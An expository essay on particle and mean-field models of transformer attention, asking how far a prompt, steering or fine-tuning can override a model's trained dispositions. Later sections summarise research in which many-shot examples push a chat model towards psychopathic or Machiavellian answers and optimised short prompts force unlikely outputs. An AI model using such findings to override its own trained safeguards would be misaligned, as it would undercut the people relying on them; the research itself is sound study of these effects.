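# Token clustering in transformers and the power of context over trained dispositions

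## Transformers described as systems of interacting particles

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and updates all the vectors through a series of layers before predicting the next token. Since 2019, researchers have studied this process as the motion of a system of particles. Each token is a point in a space of many dimensions, and the other tokens pull on it as it passes through the layers. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how the tokens pull on one another. The context, meaning all the text the model receives before it answers, determines where the points start. This picture therefore bears on how far a prompt can shift a tendency that training left in the weights.

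*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of this question on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with about eight billion weights. The researchers showed the model statements and asked whether it would say such a thing, Yes or No. By default, the model gives a low probability to the answers that a psychopathic, Machiavellian or narcissistic character would choose. The researchers then placed up to 128 ready-made exchanges before the question, in which the assistant always answered as that character would. The first few examples changed the model's answers little, but with more examples its agreement with them rose steeply and then levelled off near the maximum. This is called in-context learning, where examples in the context change the model's behaviour while its weights stay the same.

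Reversal is harder to achieve when the examples contradict the meaning of a word. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) told the same model to label film reviews POS or NEG and gave it eight examples with the labels swapped. Without examples, the model had correctly labelled 90.4% of the reviews in one standard collection. With the swapped examples, it followed the swap on 52.6% of them, about the rate expected by chance. Eight examples are far fewer than 128, so the two results do not directly conflict. But Bigelow and colleagues met the same difficulty when they permuted the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news, and the model needed substantially more examples than it had for the characters. Fine-tuning, which changes the weights by continuing training on new examples, works better. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*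 (2025), it clearly beat prompting alone on a task with Yes and No swapped.

The theorems about particle models concern the positions of vectors, and inferring a Yes or No answer from those positions takes some care. Researchers did not build these models to explain such experiments.

### What one layer does

Suppose the context contains $n$ tokens with vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$, each made of $d$ numbers. The centrepiece of a layer is attention, a weighted average over the tokens. For each pair, the layer multiplies $x_i$ by a query matrix $Q$ and $x_j$ by a key matrix $K$, and takes the inner product of the two results, a number that is large when they point the same way. A formula then turns these scores into shares:

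$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{\beta\langle Qx_i,\,Kx_j\rangle}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}e^{\beta\langle Qx_i,\,Kx_k\rangle}}$$

The exponential makes every share positive, and the denominator makes the shares of token $i$ add up to one. Token $i$ receives the average $\sum_j A_{ij}Vx_j$, where $V$ is the value matrix, which is set by training, as are $Q$ and $K$. $Q$ and $K$ determine how much each token counts in the average, and $V$ determines what it passes on.

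The number $\beta$ sets how sharply attention is focused. At $\beta=0$ every token gets the same share of attention, $1/n$, and at large $\beta$ nearly all the attention goes to the token with the highest score. Many of the papers call $\beta$ an inverse temperature, a term from physics. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) point out in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* that practical models divide the scores by $\sqrt{d}$, and that $\beta$ stands for the combined effect of this division and the typical size of $Q$ and $K$, rather than a separate parameter.

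The layer adds the average to the old vector rather than replacing it. The particle picture depends on this addition, called a residual connection, because it turns each layer into a displacement. After attention, the feed-forward network transforms each token separately, using two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them. Its result is also added to the old vector.

In models that generate text, token $i$ averages only over itself and earlier tokens, so the sums run over $j\le i$. This restriction, called causal masking, lets the model generate each new token without recomputing the earlier ones. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024) gives the particle version. The first token moves as if it were alone, and no token is affected by those after it. In the Llama experiment, the examples therefore act on the question that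 follows them, but not the reverse.

### Layers as time, tokens on a sphere

With residual connections, every layer has the form $X_{k+1}=X_k+F_k(X_k)$, where $X_k$ denotes all the token vectors at layer $k$. Euler's method solves a differential equation approximately by computing the velocity at the present position, moving in a straight line at that velocity for a time $\Delta t$, and repeating. A residual layer is one such step with velocity $F_k(X_k)$ and $\Delta t=1$. The particle models replace the stack of layers with the smooth motion $\dot X=F_t(X)$, where the dot means the rate of change and the time $t$ is depth in the network.

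*Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper to describe a transformer as a system of interacting particles. It treats attention as the interaction between particles and the feed-forward network as the motion each particle would make by itself. *Sinkformers* (Sander, Ablin and colleagues, 2021) dropped the feed-forward network, took the limit of infinite depth and followed the distribution of the tokens. It justified the limit by the depth of real models such as GPT-3, which has 96 layers. But each layer is a step of size one, which is not small in itself, so the smooth curve in the limit stays close to the real layers only if each layer changes the vectors slightly. According to the later mathematical papers, their proofs also work for separate steps.

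*The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) contains the first clustering theorems. Its model uses the same $Q$, $K$ and $V$ at every depth and has no normalisation. As a result, the token vectors can grow exponentially, so the theorems are about rescaled tokens.

Real transformers prevent this growth, commonly by dividing each vector by its length and then multiplying its coordinates by trained factors. In *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, Geshkovski and colleagues set these factors to one. Every vector then has length one, so the tokens lie on a sphere in $d$ dimensions and differ only in direction. This simplification has some support from one older language model, ALBERT XLarge v2, which uses the same weights in every layer. Its factors average 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.008, which is close to shrinking all coordinates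 equally, and equal shrinking would keep the tokens on a sphere. Many newer models, including the Llama family, normalise the vectors before attention and let their lengths vary. Rigollet's survey *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2026) shows that the directions still follow the same equation in that case, except that tokens with longer vectors turn more slowly.

The self-attention equation on the sphere is

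$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\mathbf P^{\perp}_{x_i}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n}A_{ij}\,Vx_j\Big),\qquad \mathbf P^{\perp}_{x}y=y-\langle x,y\rangle x .$$

The left side is the velocity of token $i$ as it moves through the depth of the network. The bracket contains the weighted average from the attention step, with the shares $A_{ij}$ as above. The projection $\mathbf P^{\perp}_{x_i}$ removes the part of that average that points along $x_i$ and would only lengthen the vector. The rest lies along the surface and turns the token.

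Suppose two tokens are at right angles and $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are all the identity matrix. With $\beta=1$, token 1's attention weight is $e/(e+1)\approx0.73$ on itself and $0.27$ on token 2. The projection removes token 1's contribution to itself, so token 1 starts to move towards token 2 at speed 0.27, and token 2 starts to move towards token 1 at the same speed. With $\beta=5$ the speed falls to about 0.007, forty times slower, because almost all of each token's attention weight is now on itself. High sharpness therefore weakens the pull between tokens that are far apart.

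Training sets $Q$, $K$, $V$ and in effect $\beta$, while the context sets the starting positions $x_i(0)$. Training also affects the starting positions, because each is a learned vector for the word plus a code for its place in the text. The force on a token depends on where the other tokens are, so a different context produces different forces under the same law. The ways of changing a model's behaviour enter the equation at different points. Examples in a prompt add particles, and fine-tuning changes the matrices. Activation steering, in which an experimenter adds a chosen vector to the model's internal activations, displaces particles partway through their motion, which then continues from the new positions.

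The model produces its answer in a last step that the equation does not cover. It compares the final vector of the last token with an output vector for each possible next token, and a larger inner product means a higher probability. The answer to a Yes-or-No question therefore depends on how far the final vector points towards Yes rather than No. Predicting the answer from a theorem about where the tokens end up also requires working out which positions lead to which word.

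### Clouds of tokens and their energy

Without causal masking, the equation has no regard for the order of the list. A token's velocity depends on its own position and on how all the tokens spread over the sphere, whichever of them comes first. One can therefore forget the individual tokens and follow their distribution, $\mu$. For a real prompt, $\mu$ consists of $n$ separate points of equal mass. In the mean-field limit $n$ grows without bound, and $\mu$ can become a smooth cloud. It obeys the continuity equation,

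$$\partial_t\mu+\operatorname{div}(\mu\,v[\mu])=0,$$

which is the bookkeeping rule for a fluid: the density at a place changes only because material flows in or out. Here $v[\mu]$ is the velocity that the self-attention equation gives to a token at each place, and it depends on the cloud itself.

Geshkovski and colleagues recall a classical bound on the gap between the cloud and an actual prompt. At depth $t$, the gap is at most the initial gap times a factor that grows exponentially with $t$. If the starting positions are random, the initial gap shrinks like $n^{-1/(d-1)}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the dimension. For a thousand tokens in a thousand dimensions, this factor is 0.993, which is practically no reduction. Other ways of measuring the gap give better rates in some cases, but at the size of a real model this bound guarantees next to nothing about a particular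 prompt.

The other tool is the interaction energy,

$$\mathsf E=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\frac{e^{\beta\langle x_i,\,x_j\rangle}}{2\beta}.$$

The energy is $e$ raised to the power of $\beta$ times the inner product of two tokens, averaged over all pairs and divided by $2\beta$. For a smooth cloud, an integral over $\mu$ replaces the sum. The closer together the tokens are, the higher the energy. For the two tokens at right angles with $\beta=1$, it is 0.93, and if they merge it is 1.36. When $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are all the identity, the energy never falls as depth increases. It is lowest when the tokens are spread perfectly evenly over the sphere and highest when they all sit at one point, so the tokens always move towards greater concentration. If $V$ is minus the identity, the tokens repel each other and the energy goes down instead. Much of the theory of clustering relies on the energy changing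 in only one direction, including the finding that tokens can stay for a long time in several separate groups, where the energy has almost no slope.

The proof that tokens follow the steepest ascent on this landscape, in a suitably adapted geometry, requires $Q^\top K$ to be symmetric and equal to $V$, which training does not enforce. Causal masking removes this steepest-ascent structure entirely, so Karagodin and colleagues had to find other methods for that case.

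On a circle, where $d=2$, each token is an angle, and with $Q$, $K$ and $V$ equal to the identity and $\beta=0$ the equation becomes the Kuramoto model of 1975, which describes how coupled oscillators synchronise. In the general model, each oscillator has its own natural frequency, and weak coupling fails to synchronise them. The transformer corresponds to the case where all the frequencies are equal, and the oscillators then synchronise from almost any starting position. Transformers are also closely related to models of opinion dynamics, in which people drift towards the average view of those who already think much as they do.

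### What the basic model leaves out

For a question about trained tendencies, the basic model's most serious omission is the feed-forward network. Geshkovski and colleagues called it critically important in applications and beyond the reach of their methods. Rigollet expects that it can be added later without altering the core behaviour. *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (2026) adds it to the equation and reports no additional difficulty, but adding the term does not prove where the tokens then go. Unlike attention, the feed-forward network moves a token according to that token's position alone. If two prompts bring a token to the same point at the same depth, the network moves it identically in both. A trained disposition could act in this way, pushing the token towards the default answer whatever the other tokens do. This is an inference from the form of the equation, and the basic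 model cannot test it because it has no feed-forward term. *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics* (2026) addresses this omission.

Real layers also run several attention steps, called heads, in parallel, each with its own $Q$, $K$ and $V$. The equation adds their effects, so several pulls act on each token at once, possibly in different directions. *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* lets the number of heads become infinite, but it uses the same collection of heads at every depth.

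Except in designs such as ALBERT, real models have different weights in each layer, so the law governing the forces between tokens changes as the tokens move. Recent work models these changing weights as random. Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026), in *Homogenized Transformers*, draw new random weights for every layer and head. Depending on how depth, step size and the number of heads scale together, they obtain either a smooth motion or one with random noise that all tokens share. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) also starts from random layers and argues that the usual mean-field approach loses this randomness. Both papers describe untrained networks, which have no trained disposition for a prompt to override.

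## What it would mean for context to override a trained disposition

A trained disposition is a tendency to answer in a certain way that a model's weights produce when the context does not push against it. Whether a prompt overrides such a tendency depends on what the model would have answered without that prompt, so every judgement needs a baseline. A convenient measure is the log-odds of an answer $y$ to a question $q$ in a context $C$, the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative:

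$$L(y\mid C)=\log\frac{p(y\mid C,q)}{1-p(y\mid C,q)},\qquad \Delta=L(y\mid C)-L(y\mid\varnothing).$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the baseline, where the model receives only the question, and $\Delta$ is the shift that the context causes. Log-odds are zero at a probability of 50%. They suit strong defaults better than probabilities, which hardly move near 0 and 1. A rise from 98% to 99.5% is a shift of 1.4 in log-odds, more than three times the shift from 50% to 60%. Bigelow and colleagues use the same scale for their character experiment, with a fixed term for the model's default and another that grows with the number of examples.

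Context reinforces a disposition if it raises the log-odds of the answer that was already most likely at baseline. It selects an answer if the weights alone left several open and the context makes one of them the most likely. It overrides the disposition if an answer that the weights disfavoured becomes more likely than not. If the context makes the default answer less likely but no other answer becomes more likely than not, it has only weakened the default.

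The border between selection and override is arbitrary. For example, one could call an answer disfavoured when its baseline probability is below 10% (log-odds below −2.2). The size of the shift is therefore more informative than the label.

### Four hard cases

Krishna Kumar's experiment on film reviews with swapped labels looks like a failed override. If we treat the share of correct answers as a probability, the log-odds of the true label fell from 2.2 without examples to −0.1 with eight swapped ones. The examples almost exactly cancelled the default, leaving neither label clearly favored. The paper's headline measure can't show whether an override occurred, because an answer counts as a "semantic override" only if it matches both the true label and the swapped one. No answer can do that, so the reported rate of zero was guaranteed.

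Examples with swapped labels do not always push the model towards the swapped answers. When the model had to judge whether two questions from Quora meant the same thing, its accuracy was 40.6% without examples and 71.6% with swapped-label examples. Something else in the examples, perhaps the format or the kind of task, outweighed their labels. The definitions above therefore refer to a context's effect, not its apparent message.

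Overriding a single answer seems to be much easier than reversing a rule. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six small base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, eight short descriptions of animals, each followed by a label. Without examples, the models that Liu checked were right 90 to 100% of the time. When all eight examples were labeled "cat", the models rated "dog" as more likely than "cat" for at most 12% of the descriptions of dogs. When all eight examples instead carried the same nonsense word, four models gave that word more than 92% of the probability, which is a clear override. When the labels varied among five nonsense words, the five together got 42 to 67%, but each got only about 8 to 13%. No single answer exceeded 50%, so by the definition above the varied labels drastically weakened the default without overriding it. With either set of nonsense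 labels, "dog" got less than 0.2% of the probability (log-odds below −6.2).

A single answer is probably easier to override because a model can copy a label without understanding the description, whereas swapping labels requires it to work out the right one and then give the other. Small models sometimes manage this, however. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested learned swapped labels on tasks that rely on contextual knowledge.

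Role-play is a second hard case. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) treats a persona as a stable profile of dispositions that can recur across conversations. It discusses an account on which a model learns many characters from its initial training on text, and later training makes the helpful assistant more likely without deleting the others. On this account, a request to play a villain selects one of those characters. If the request raises the probability of a villainous answer from 2% to 90%, it also overrides the default answer. Both descriptions can be true because selecting a character and changing the most likely answer are different outcomes, so a claim of override has to specify which outcome it is about.

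Some evidence supports such a repertoire. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment that prompted models to play 275 roles and averaged the internal vectors for each role. In Gemma 2 27B, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles, though in Llama 3.3 70B it took 19. *Many Are My Names* (2026) finds that personas separate progressively from the default assistant from layer to layer, which in the particle picture means that their trajectories diverge with depth.

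In the third case, the system prompt (instructions that a developer places before the conversation) only repeats the model's default. Telling a polite model to be polite can reinforce its politeness but cannot override anything. The answers may look the same with and without the prompt, so a more sensitive test is to count how many contrary examples it takes to change the model's behaviour in each condition. If the number is the same, the system prompt was redundant.

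Finally, a model trained to follow instructions is disposed to obey them. An instruction to answer an English question in French overrides the model's default language, but the model also expresses its disposition to obey when it complies. The baseline for the first disposition is the language the model would use without the instruction, and the baseline for the second is how often it follows instructions of this kind. A context overrides obedience only if it makes the model ignore an instruction it would otherwise have followed. In a broad sense, the weights dispose a model to everything it does in response to a prompt, so "override" only makes sense relative to a particular default.

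In such models, even the baseline includes some context, namely the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. When Liu gave instruction-trained models the examples with uniform labels but no chat markers, accuracy was 52 to 87 percentage points lower than with balanced labels. With the markers, the gap in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was only 18 points, although the effect differed between model families. A fair comparison keeps the format and the task instruction fixed and varies only the text under test.

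### Where each intervention acts

Let $X_0$ be the starting vectors of the question, $\theta$ the weights, and $\Phi_\theta^{s\to T}$ the motion that the layers produce from depth $s$ to the last layer $T$. The final positions are then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{with added context:}\quad & \Phi_\theta^{0\to T}(C_0,X_0)\\
\text{after fine-tuning:}\quad & \Phi_{\theta'}^{0\to T}(X_0)\\
\text{with steering:}\quad & \Phi_\theta^{s\to T}\big(\Phi_\theta^{0\to s}(X_0)+m\,v\big)
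\end{aligned}$$

Here $C_0$ stands for the particles the context adds, $\theta'$ for the fine-tuned weights, and $v$ for the steering vector, with strength $m$. Context and steering change positions, and fine-tuning changes forces. Rewording the question changes $X_0$ itself. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2026) uses the second formula, which keeps the starting points and changes the forces, to study when fine-tuning moves the clusters.

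The division between positions and forces is less sharp than these formulas suggest. Suppose attention passes a vector $a$ to the feed-forward network when the question stands alone, and $a+\delta$ when context comes first. If $W$ is the first matrix of that network, then

$$W(a+\delta)=\Big(W+\frac{W\delta\,a^{\top}}{\|a\|^2}\Big)a.$$

The left side is the network's response with context, and the right side is its response without context but with altered weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove this kind of equivalence for a block made of attention and a feed-forward network. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends it and shows that the change to the matrix has rank one, the lowest rank a non-zero matrix can have. But this change depends on both $a$ and $\delta$, so it differs for each question and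 context and disappears with them, while fine-tuned weights apply to every later prompt.

Fine-tuning can also amount to steering. Beckmann and Butlin point out that it may simply teach the model to add one constant vector at every pass. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a more general equivalence between changes to weights and changes to activations, which holds for small changes and may fail for large ones. *Why Steering Works* (2026) expresses both methods as changes to a layer's matrix and its bias, the constant vector the layer adds, with steering changing only the bias. Fine-tuning is therefore not necessarily stronger than a prompt just because it acts on the forces, since the size of the change and the range of inputs it affects also matter.

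### From clusters to behaviour

Connecting the clustering theorems to dispositions takes a separate argument, which no single paper appears to make in full. Koubbi and colleagues come closest in their work on forgetting. They treat movements of the clusters as a proxy for lost abilities, because a model computes its predictions from its final vectors.

The argument needs two terms from the study of dynamical systems. An attractor is a state towards which the dynamics lead, and its basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. The steps are then:

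1. Trained models follow dynamics close to the idealised ones.
2. The final position of the last token fixes the output.
3. Dispositions correspond to attractors set by the weights.
4. So context matters only as far as it changes which attractor the last token reaches, or how near it gets.

If this were right, the three definitions would have geometric counterparts. In reinforcement, the context would bring the last token closer to the default's attractor by the final layer. In selection, the question alone would leave the token near the border between two basins, and the context would determine which one it ends up in. In override, the context would move the token from well inside the default's basin into another basin.

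Measurements of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, cast doubt on the first premise. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, averaged the directions of all the tokens at each layer. The length of this average is 1 when all tokens point the same way and near 0 when they are evenly scattered. With random weights, it rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the layers, much as the idealised model predicts. With trained weights, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. The learned starting vectors were already aligned, so attention had no scattered tokens to gather. However, a single average cannot reveal separate groups, and the online analysis *transformers resist their own architecture* found tokens clustered about half the time. Judging this premise requires more comparisons of trained and random weights, in several models.

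Premise 2 is true almost by definition for a single next word, because the model computes its probabilities from that position alone. The difficulty is that knowing the cluster may not be enough to predict the word. For two candidate words with output vectors $u_a$ and $u_b$, and a normalised final vector $h$,

$$\log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}=\langle h,\,u_a-u_b\rangle .$$

Suppose two possible final vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.99, close enough to count as one cluster. The distance between them is still 14% of their length. If the length of $h$ times the length of $u_a-u_b$ is 50, an illustrative figure, the log-odds of word $a$ against word $b$ can differ by as much as 7 between the two vectors. That is enough to raise the probability of $a$ relative to $b$ from 3% to 97%. Geshkovski and colleagues relate clustering to next-word prediction through the final distribution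 of all the tokens, but a model that generates text uses only the last token's final vector to predict the next word. Measured log-odds are therefore better evidence about behaviour than the number of clusters.

Longer answers need many passes through the layers, and each generated token joins the context for the next pass. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, steered Llama 3 8B Instruct only at the first token of its reply to "Why is the sky blue?" This changed the context for the rest of the reply. The model refused to answer, and the later tokens also tended to fall in the region typical of refusals.

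The same experiments provide the best support for premise 3 but also raise a serious objection to it. Finlayson and colleagues passed circles of artificial vectors through several layers and measured where the layers squeezed neighbouring vectors together or pulled them apart. Vectors from real text lay in regions of low stretching, separated by barriers of high stretching. Refusals and compliant answers lay in different regions, as did English and Chinese text. Adjusting the steering strength so that each vector landed in the Chinese region also worked somewhat better than using one tuned strength for all vectors. On web text, 77.9% of next words were in Chinese with the adjusted strengths, compared with 74.8% with the single strength.

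But the researchers attribute this attraction mainly to the feed-forward networks, which the clustering theorems leave out. The English and Chinese regions remained even after the researchers removed the surrounding text, which left a token with almost nothing to cluster with. So the weights may well create basins that correspond to dispositions, with token clustering contributing little.

The attractors also need not form a short list fixed by the weights. In the first clustering theorems of Geshkovski and colleagues, the value matrix determines the type of final arrangement, but the initial tokens determine where the clusters lie. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) finds a continuous, high-dimensional family of clustered end states in another idealised model. In trained models, *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) reports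 attractors at different layers for different concepts. Real models also have a limited number of layers, so a token may never reach the state it is moving towards. Premise 3 therefore depends on how much the value matrix and the starting positions each determine the final arrangement in deep models, and on whether models return to their defaults after being pushed away from them.

Even if the premises hold, the conclusion has another problem, because context can create or remove attractors as well as determine which one the last token reaches. A 20-token prompt and a 2,000-token prompt are systems of different sizes, each with its own attractors, and the other tokens are part of the force field acting on the last token.

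In Liu's "cat" examples, the last token came close to the trained answer and then moved away from it, rather than steadily approaching one attractor. Liu compared the intermediate vectors of Llama-3.2-1B with the output vectors, which gives a rough reading of what the model would answer at each layer. For descriptions of dogs, the correct answer led in nearly 100% of cases at layers 9 to 11 and in none by layer 14.

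Attention was responsible for much of this kind of override in another model, Pythia-1B. Liu replaced the attention outputs in three layers with those from a run with correctly labelled examples, which restored 98% of the lost probability. Replacing the feed-forward outputs had little effect. Together with the results of Finlayson and colleagues, this suggests that the feed-forward networks preserve the default while attention brings in the influence of the context. Neither paper tested this explanation. A direct test would measure, on one task, how far attention moves the last token in each layer and how far the feed-forward network moves it back.

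## How far context can move a token in one attention layer

In each layer, attention gives a token a weighted average of value vectors. Context tokens can change this average by taking more of the weight or by adding value vectors that the question lacked. Both effects have limits that follow from the attention formula, without any assumption about clustering.

### The context's share of attention

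Take a question whose tokens form a set $D$, and put context tokens in front of it, forming a set $C$. For token $i$ of the question, let $w_{ij}=e^{\beta\langle Qx_i,\,Kx_j\rangle}$ be the weight of token $j$ before division by the total, and let $Z_D$ and $Z_C$ be the sums of these weights over the two sets. Without context, token $i$ receives the average $a_D=\frac{1}{Z_D}\sum_{j\in D}w_{ij}Vx_j$. Let $a_C$ be the same kind of average over the context alone. With both sets present, the output is

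$$\frac{Z_D\,a_D+Z_C\,a_C}{Z_D+Z_C}=(1-\lambda)\,a_D+\lambda\,a_C,\qquad \lambda=\frac{Z_C}{Z_D+Z_C}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the context's share of the token's attention. The context moves the output a fraction $\lambda$ of the way along the straight line from $a_D$ to $a_C$.

Adding context doesn't change how the token divides the rest of its attention among the original tokens. If it gave "not" twice as much attention as "good" before, it still does, because the added context shrinks both shares by the same factor.

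In the first layer, the split is exact for models that encode only the distances between tokens, such as the Llama family, because the question's tokens have the same attention scores among themselves wherever the question starts. From the second layer on, $a_D$ differs from what it would have been without the context, because the context has already moved the question's tokens.

The log-odds of the context's share $\lambda$ are $\log Z_C-\log Z_D$. A tenfold increase in context tokens of the same kind always adds 2.3 to them. A share of 10% therefore rises to 53%, and another tenfold increase takes it to 92%. Beyond that, more of the same context hardly raises the share, since it can't exceed one.

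### What the value matrix allows

The attention shares are positive and add up to one, so the output always lies in the convex hull of the value vectors, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. For any direction $u$,

$$\min_j\,\langle u,Vx_j\rangle\;\le\;\langle u,\text{output}\rangle\;\le\;\max_j\,\langle u,Vx_j\rangle .$$

So the output can't point further towards an answer than the value vector of the most favourable single token, however long the context is.

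Suppose $u$ is the direction that favours Yes over No, and the question's own average scores −1 along it (the numbers here are invented). If the context's average scores 0.5, the output crosses zero when the context has two thirds of the attention. If it scores 2, one third is enough. If it scores −0.2, the output stays on the side of No whatever share the context has, so a longer context of the same kind would not change the sign.

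Training fixes $V$, which limits the directions in which context can move the output. If $V$ maps every token to a vector at right angles to $u$, no context can move the output along $u$ in that layer. Real attention heads have many directions like $u$. In Llama-3.1-8B, token vectors have 4,096 dimensions, but each head passes information through only 128, so a single head can move the output in at most 128 independent directions.

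These limits apply only to what one head adds to the token. The feed-forward network can then turn a small displacement into a large one in a different direction, so the whole layer may still produce an answer that attention can't produce directly.

### How many tokens it takes

A made-up example shows how the number of context tokens trades off against their similarity. Suppose that $n_c$ context tokens all have the score $s_c$ with the token in question, before multiplication by $\beta$, and that $n_d$ question tokens all have the score $s_d$. The ratio of the attention they receive is

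$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}=\frac{n_c}{n_d}\,e^{\beta(s_c-s_d)} .$$

The ratio of attention on the context to attention on the question scales linearly with the ratio of their token counts and exponentially with the difference in similarity, and a larger $\beta$ makes the exponential steeper. The table gives the number of context tokens per question token at which the context and the question get equal attention.

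| Attention sharpness $\beta$ | Context less similar by 0.5 | Context more similar by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 90 | 0.011 |

To get as much attention as a question of 20 tokens, the less similar context needs about 33 tokens at $\beta=1$ and about 1,800 at $\beta=9$. To get 90% of the attention, it needs nine times as many. When the context is the better match, a single context token at $\beta=9$ gets as much attention as 90 question tokens. High sharpness therefore makes a default harder to change with text that matches poorly, but easier to change with text that matches well.

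Real contexts contain both tokens that score lower than the question's tokens and tokens that score as high. Suppose that, before multiplying by $\beta$, 99 of 100 context tokens score 0.5 lower than the question's tokens and one scores the same. The 99 together get about 60 times as much attention as the one at $\beta=1$, but only 1.1 times as much at $\beta=9$. If trained heads are sharp, meaning $\beta$ is large, the effect of a long example could come mostly from one or two of its tokens.

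The share of attention at which two answers are equally likely depends on the value vectors. In the Yes-or-No example above, it was either one third or two thirds, so equal attention did not make the answers equally likely.

### Outputs that a short prompt cannot reach

Control theory studies which states an operator can steer a system into. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies it to attention. $m$ tokens are fixed, and a user may choose $k$ more freely, up to a maximum vector length. The paper's self-attention control theorem gives a condition under which no choice of these $k$ tokens makes the layer produce a desired output $y^*$.

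The proof uses the split. Divide $a_D$, the output without the prompt, into a part along $y^*$ and a part $a_D^{\perp}$ at right angles to it. To produce $y^*$ exactly, the prompt has to cancel the second part, so $(1-\lambda)\,a_D^{\perp}+\lambda\,a_C^{\perp}=0$. Now suppose that no prompt token can have a weight above $e^{S}$ or a value vector longer than $M$. The ratio $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ equals $Z_C/Z_D$, which is then at most $k\,e^{S}/Z_D$. The desired output is therefore unreachable if

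$$\|a_D^{\perp}\|>k\,\frac{e^{S}M}{Z_D}.$$

The left side measures how far the fixed tokens pull the output off the desired line. The right side is the largest correction that $k$ prompt tokens could make. The weights determine $S$ and $M$ through the largest factors by which $Q$, $K$ and $V$ can stretch a vector. The condition needs to hold at only one of the $m$ tokens, because the theorem requires the right output at all of them.

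When the fixed tokens attract one another more strongly, $Z_D$ is larger, which lowers the right side and rules out more outputs. The paper's discussion wrongly says that a larger $Z_D$ may make outputs easier to reach.

The right side grows in proportion to $k$, so the condition fails once the prompt is long enough. Some outputs are still unreachable, because every output must lie in the convex hull of the available value vectors. For example, no prompt of any length can produce an output with a larger norm than all of those vectors.

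For short prompts, the theorem is also weaker than it looks, because it allows for prompt tokens that match the queries perfectly, which real words rarely do. If prompt vectors and fixed vectors have the same maximum length, as they do on the sphere, then $\|a_D^{\perp}\|$ is at most $M$ and $Z_D$ is at most $m\,e^{S}$. The inequality can then hold only if $k<m$, so the theorem rules out nothing once the prompt is as long as the text it is meant to influence.

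Bhargava and colleagues also tested whole models, which the theorem doesn't cover. They used Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, all from 2023. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed in front of the passage, would make a chosen token the most likely next one. The prompts didn't have to be meaningful text. When the chosen token was the one that really came next, they found such a prompt in 97.2% of cases for Falcon-7b, 98.6% for Llama-7b and 97.0% for Falcon-40b. For the 75 tokens with the highest probability under each model, the figures were 89.4%, 85.5% and 85.7%, in the same order.

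The researchers then drew targets at random from Falcon-7b's whole vocabulary, so most were initially very unlikely, and the success rate fell to 46.4%. Some of the least likely tokens still became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer, and among the targets the researchers reached, the original rank hardly predicted how long the prompt had to be. All these rates are lower bounds, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists.

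Not every success was an override as defined earlier, because a token can be the most likely of tens of thousands and still have a probability well below 50%. The experiments also controlled only one token, while a disposition usually shows in whole answers. But the experiments do show that a short context can make a token the most likely one even when its baseline probability was low.

Even when a prompt that produces a desired output exists, it can be hard to find. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a text prompt of limited length can bring a given model's error on a task below a given level. No efficient general method is known for NP-complete problems.

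### Trained prefixes and the attention pattern

Text prompts can use only the vectors that the model has learned for words. Prefix-tuning removes this restriction. It keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a set of free vectors, which every attention layer treats as extra tokens in front of the input. A text prompt is therefore unlikely to produce a change that prefix-tuning cannot.

Li and Liang (2021), who introduced the method in *Prefix-Tuning*, found that performance improved with prefix length up to about 200 vectors for summarising and 10 for turning tables into sentences, then dropped slightly. Training prefix vectors only at the input, which is closer to writing a prompt, worked significantly worse than training them at every layer.

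*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) argues that a prefix can add a bias to an attention layer's output but can't change how the input tokens distribute their attention among themselves. For a single layer, this follows from the split, which doesn't change the ratios inside $a_D$. A task that requires the model to compare words in a new way would then need new weights.

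Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, replied that the argument holds for shallow transformers but not for deep ones. They trained prefixes for Llama-2-7B-Chat and compared the last layer's attention pattern with that of the original model. They removed the prefix's columns and rescaled the rest, which leaves exactly the ratios that a prefix can't change within one layer. The patterns still differed clearly, because earlier layers had moved the input tokens and so changed their queries and keys in the last layer.

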